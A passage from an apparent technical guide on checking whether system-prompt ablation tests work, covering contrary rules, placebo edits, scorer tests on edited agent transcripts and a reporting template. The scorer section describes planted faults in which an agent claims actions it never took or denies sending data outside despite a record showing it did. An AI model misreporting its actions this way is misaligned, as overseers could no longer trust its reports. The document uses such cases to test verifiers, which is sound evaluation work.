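Ten runs per reversal are usually enough. Suppose a control passes if at least five of ten runs produce the outcome the contrary rule specifies. If the agent obeys 86% of the time, the control will pass 99.9% of the time. If the reversal has no effect and the outcome occurs in 5% of runs anyway, the control will pass less than once in 10,000 times. These figures assume independent runs, so the team should spread the ten runs over several scenarios. Reversing all 39 instructions in the median file would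 take 390 runs, plus a batch with the original prompt. With a 5% significance test, about two of the 39 reversals would appear to have an effect even if none did.

Planted faults are simpler than most real ones. According to *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019), the 1978 paper that introduced mutation testing contains the conjecture that many tests that catch simple errors also catch much more complex ones. Nobody has established this for prompts. A suite that detects reversed rules may still miss a slight weakening of the same rules, so graded controls are useful too.

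Software can help write the contrary rules. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that extracts a prompt's rules, writes the opposite of each one and generates tests from both. For example, one prompt asks for a word's part of speech and demands only the tag, so the opposite rule asks for the tag and its full name. The tool links every test to one rule, which partly makes up for the lack of a coverage measure for prompts. In all four models tested, tests based on the opposite rules provoked more violations than tests based on the original rules.

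PromptPex uses the opposite rules only to write harder test inputs and doesn't put them into the prompt. A team could reuse them as contrary instructions but should check them first, because a language model that compared the extracted rules with the original prompts found a basis for only 89% of the rules on average.

### Controls for the scorer

If the scorer is a language model, the team can test it separately by editing recorded transcripts. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, did this on a large scale. They took records of a personal-assistant agent at work and made 637 pairs, each with a faulty version and a matching clean one. The pairs cover 13 kinds of fault, including these:

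| Change to the faulty version | Change to the clean version | What the scorer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a successful tool call | None | Whether the call succeeded |
| Add a claim about an action that the agent never took | Add a claim about an action that it did take | Whether the agent did what it claims |
| Add a denial of sending anything outside, plus a record of such a message | Add only the denial | Whether a recorded action contradicts the denial |

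Because the researchers wrote the edits, they knew the right verdicts without having anyone label the records. They also screened out ambiguous cases. For example, before removing a tool call, they checked that the record contained no identical successful call, because such a call would have made the supposedly faulty version correct. In many pairs, the clean version also has an edit, which acts as a placebo, so a scorer that reacts to any added sentence will raise false alarms.

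The main score is the detection rate on faulty versions minus the false-alarm rate on clean ones. All the scorers below used GPT-5.6 Sol as their underlying model. Sauron, the researchers' own system, checks each claim against the agent's record and the final state of its files and data.

| Scorer | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 points |
| Autorubric, with the full record | 84% | 13% | 71 points |
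| Gandalf, default settings | 52% | 43% | 9 points |
| Autorubric, default settings | 51% | 68% | −17 points |

The detection rate alone would be misleading, since Autorubric under its default settings caught half the faults but also flagged more than half of the clean versions. A scorer that always gives the same verdict scores zero on 12 of the 13 kinds of fault. On the remaining kind, the right verdict is "met" for both versions, so a scorer that always answered "met" would average about 8 points (100 ÷ 13). Gandalf under its default settings scored barely higher than 8.

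Averages can also hide a weakness on one kind of fault. When the agent's claims contradicted the final state, Autorubric scored −94 points even with the full record, because it flagged the clean versions far more often than the faulty ones. A team should therefore plant the kind of fault that its own ablation might cause. Readers should treat Sauron's high score with some caution because its developers also designed the test, although they fixed its settings before running it.

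A scorer can pass such a test and still apply a rule more strictly than people do. In a separate test, Sauron's scores differed from human labels on 65 of 2,586 criteria, and in 48 of those it applied the criterion more strictly. For example, it rejected "May 22" because the criterion said "May 22, 2026."

For the refund rule, the team can take 20 transcripts in which a refund went to billing and make two copies of each, changing the queue to "general" in the first and rewording a sentence unrelated to the queue in the second. The scorer should reject the first copy and accept the second. This takes no new runs of the agent, but it tests only the scorer.

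### When a control fails

A control can fail even when the test is sound. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, damage aimed at one concept sometimes hurt a model's other predictions more than its predictions about that concept. The full results differed sharply between the two Pythia language models.

| Model and layer | Control had the wrong relative effect | Test detected the intended effect |
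|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 19% | 55% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 93% | 7% |

Only the two layers of the smaller model met the researchers' standard for a valid control, and there the test detected the effect 90% of the time overall. The researchers' main result covers all four layers, where the test confirmed 45% of the proposed interpretations, compared with 40% in the two layers with a valid control. The main result therefore doesn't depend much on the layers where the control failed, but nobody knows how many real effects the test missed in those layers.

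A second measurement, which switched on a part of the model instead of removing its contribution, supported 100 of the 222 interpretations that the original test had not supported. A prompt tester can similarly check a second outcome, such as which queue the agent names in its reply as well as which queue receives the ticket.

The same paper describes a small audit of a tool that tracks the course of a model's reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether the tool could tell real reasoning from scrambled text. As a positive control, they joined two separate solutions to the same problem, which created a genuine restart for the tool to detect. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5, the control scored 0.39 and the scrambled versions scored 0.52 to 0.59. The researchers had run the tool with a smaller language model than its developers used, and that model hardly ever registered any change.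 Without the control, the near-chance scores could have been mistaken for evidence that the tool doesn't work. The researchers rightly called the audit inconclusive and released it so that others could repeat it with the larger model.

Replacing failed controls until one passes raises the chance that a broken test will pass by accident. If a broken test has a 5% chance of passing any one control, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent controls (1 − 0.95⁵). A team may fix a fault and try again, but it should report every control that it ran. It can also narrow its conclusion. If the contrary rule works in short conversations but fails in long ones, the deletion results are informative only for the short ones.

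### Three kinds of rule

The refund routing rule is the easiest case. Before the first run, the team checks that the general queue exists in the test environment. The team also predicts that, under the contrary rule, at least half of the refunds will go to that queue and password requests will go to the same queue as before. A few edited transcripts are enough to check the program that reads the queue names.

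Suppose the prompt contains the tone rule "Apologise when the company has made a mistake." A suitable replacement is "When the company has made a mistake, explain the next step without apologising," which changes one thing that a reader can recognise. Half the scenarios should involve a mistake by the company and half a mistake by the customer, so that the team can see whether the change occurs only when the company is at fault.

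The scorer needs more care here because a program that searches for "sorry" will miss "we got this wrong." The team will probably use a language model instead, and can test it on two edited copies of each of several real replies, one with the apology removed and the other with it reworded. If the scorer passes this test and apologies are as common as before, the agent has probably ignored the contrary rule, like the agent that would not challenge its users.

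Suppose the line being tested is a safety rule, such as "Never give out a customer's address until the person asking has proved their identity." A model may refuse to follow the opposite rule. The team may also not want to write a prompt containing it, because anyone who deployed that prompt by mistake would expose real customers. For some safety rules, such as those about weapons, replies that followed the opposite rule would be dangerous even in a test environment.

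Instead of reversing the rule, the team can replace it with one that adds a harmless marker: "When someone asks for a customer's address, end the reply with the word KESTREL." If the word appears in replies to address requests and nowhere else, the edit has reached the model, the scenarios contain the right trigger, the model follows instructions in that position, and the log records the whole reply.

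The marker leaves three things untested:

- The scorer may not recognise a leaked address. The team can check this with edited transcripts that contain invented addresses.
- The scenarios may be too easy for any model to leak an address. In a closed test environment with invented customers, the team can try a weaker model or an older prompt that has leaked before.
- The model may add a word on request but never change what it discloses. A stricter rule, such as "Never give out an address, even to verified customers," tests part of this without risk. If verified customers now get refusals, the prompt can influence disclosure, at least in the cautious direction.

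Even if all these controls pass, testing a safety rule takes far more runs than testing a routing rule, because a rare failure can be serious. If the agent leaks no address in 300 independent runs without the rule, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### An order of work

The cheapest checks come first, so that the team finds faults before it pays for hundreds of runs.

1. Write down the rule, the outcome it should affect and the largest loss the team would accept. Count the scenarios that call for the rule.
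2. Test the scorer on pairs of edited transcripts.
3. Write the deletion, the contrary rule and several placebo edits. Fix the direction and pass mark for the contrary rule.
4. Save the text that the model receives under each version and compare the versions.
5. Run the contrary rule about ten times and read the replies. If it fails, find the cause before going on.
6. Calculate how many runs the largest acceptable loss requires, then run all the versions in mixed order. If the provider changes the model halfway through, the change will affect every version.
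7. Count rejected requests and search the deletion transcripts for the deleted text.
8. Report every version, including controls that failed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that an ablation result depends on the configuration in which it was obtained. The team should therefore rerun the controls whenever it changes the model, the rest of the prompt, the tools or the scenarios. If the control still passes, the test still works, but the team must also repeat the deletion. If only the scorer has changed, the team can check it on the edited pairs and then rescore the saved transcripts. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so it is worth repeating the ten contrary runs on a schedule.

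### A reporting template

A report on one deletion can fit in a short table. The entries below continue the invented refund example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule and edit | Deleted "Send refund requests to the billing queue" |
| Configuration | Model name and version, date, prompt version, available tools |
| Scenarios | Ten refund requests, four runs each per version; password requests as a check |
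| Largest acceptable loss | 15 points, set beforehand, because staff forward stray refunds within minutes |
| Delivery of the edit | Saved prompts differ only in this line; no rejected requests; no copy of the rule in the transcripts |
| Scorer check | 20 of 20 wrong queues caught; no false alarms in 20 clean copies |
| Contrary rule | Predicted: at least half of refunds to the general queue. Result: 34 of 40, against none under the original rule |
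| Placebo edits | Two rewordings: 38 and 37 of 40 to billing |
| Deletion | 37 of 40 to billing, against 38 of 40; 90% interval for the change from −13 to +8 points |
| Decision | Delete the rule, because the interval excludes a loss of 15 points |
| Not tested | Unclear or angry requests, long conversations, other models; the interval treats all runs as independent |

If the team keeps this table in the same repository as the prompt, the next maintainer can see why the line was removed and repeat the test before putting it back.
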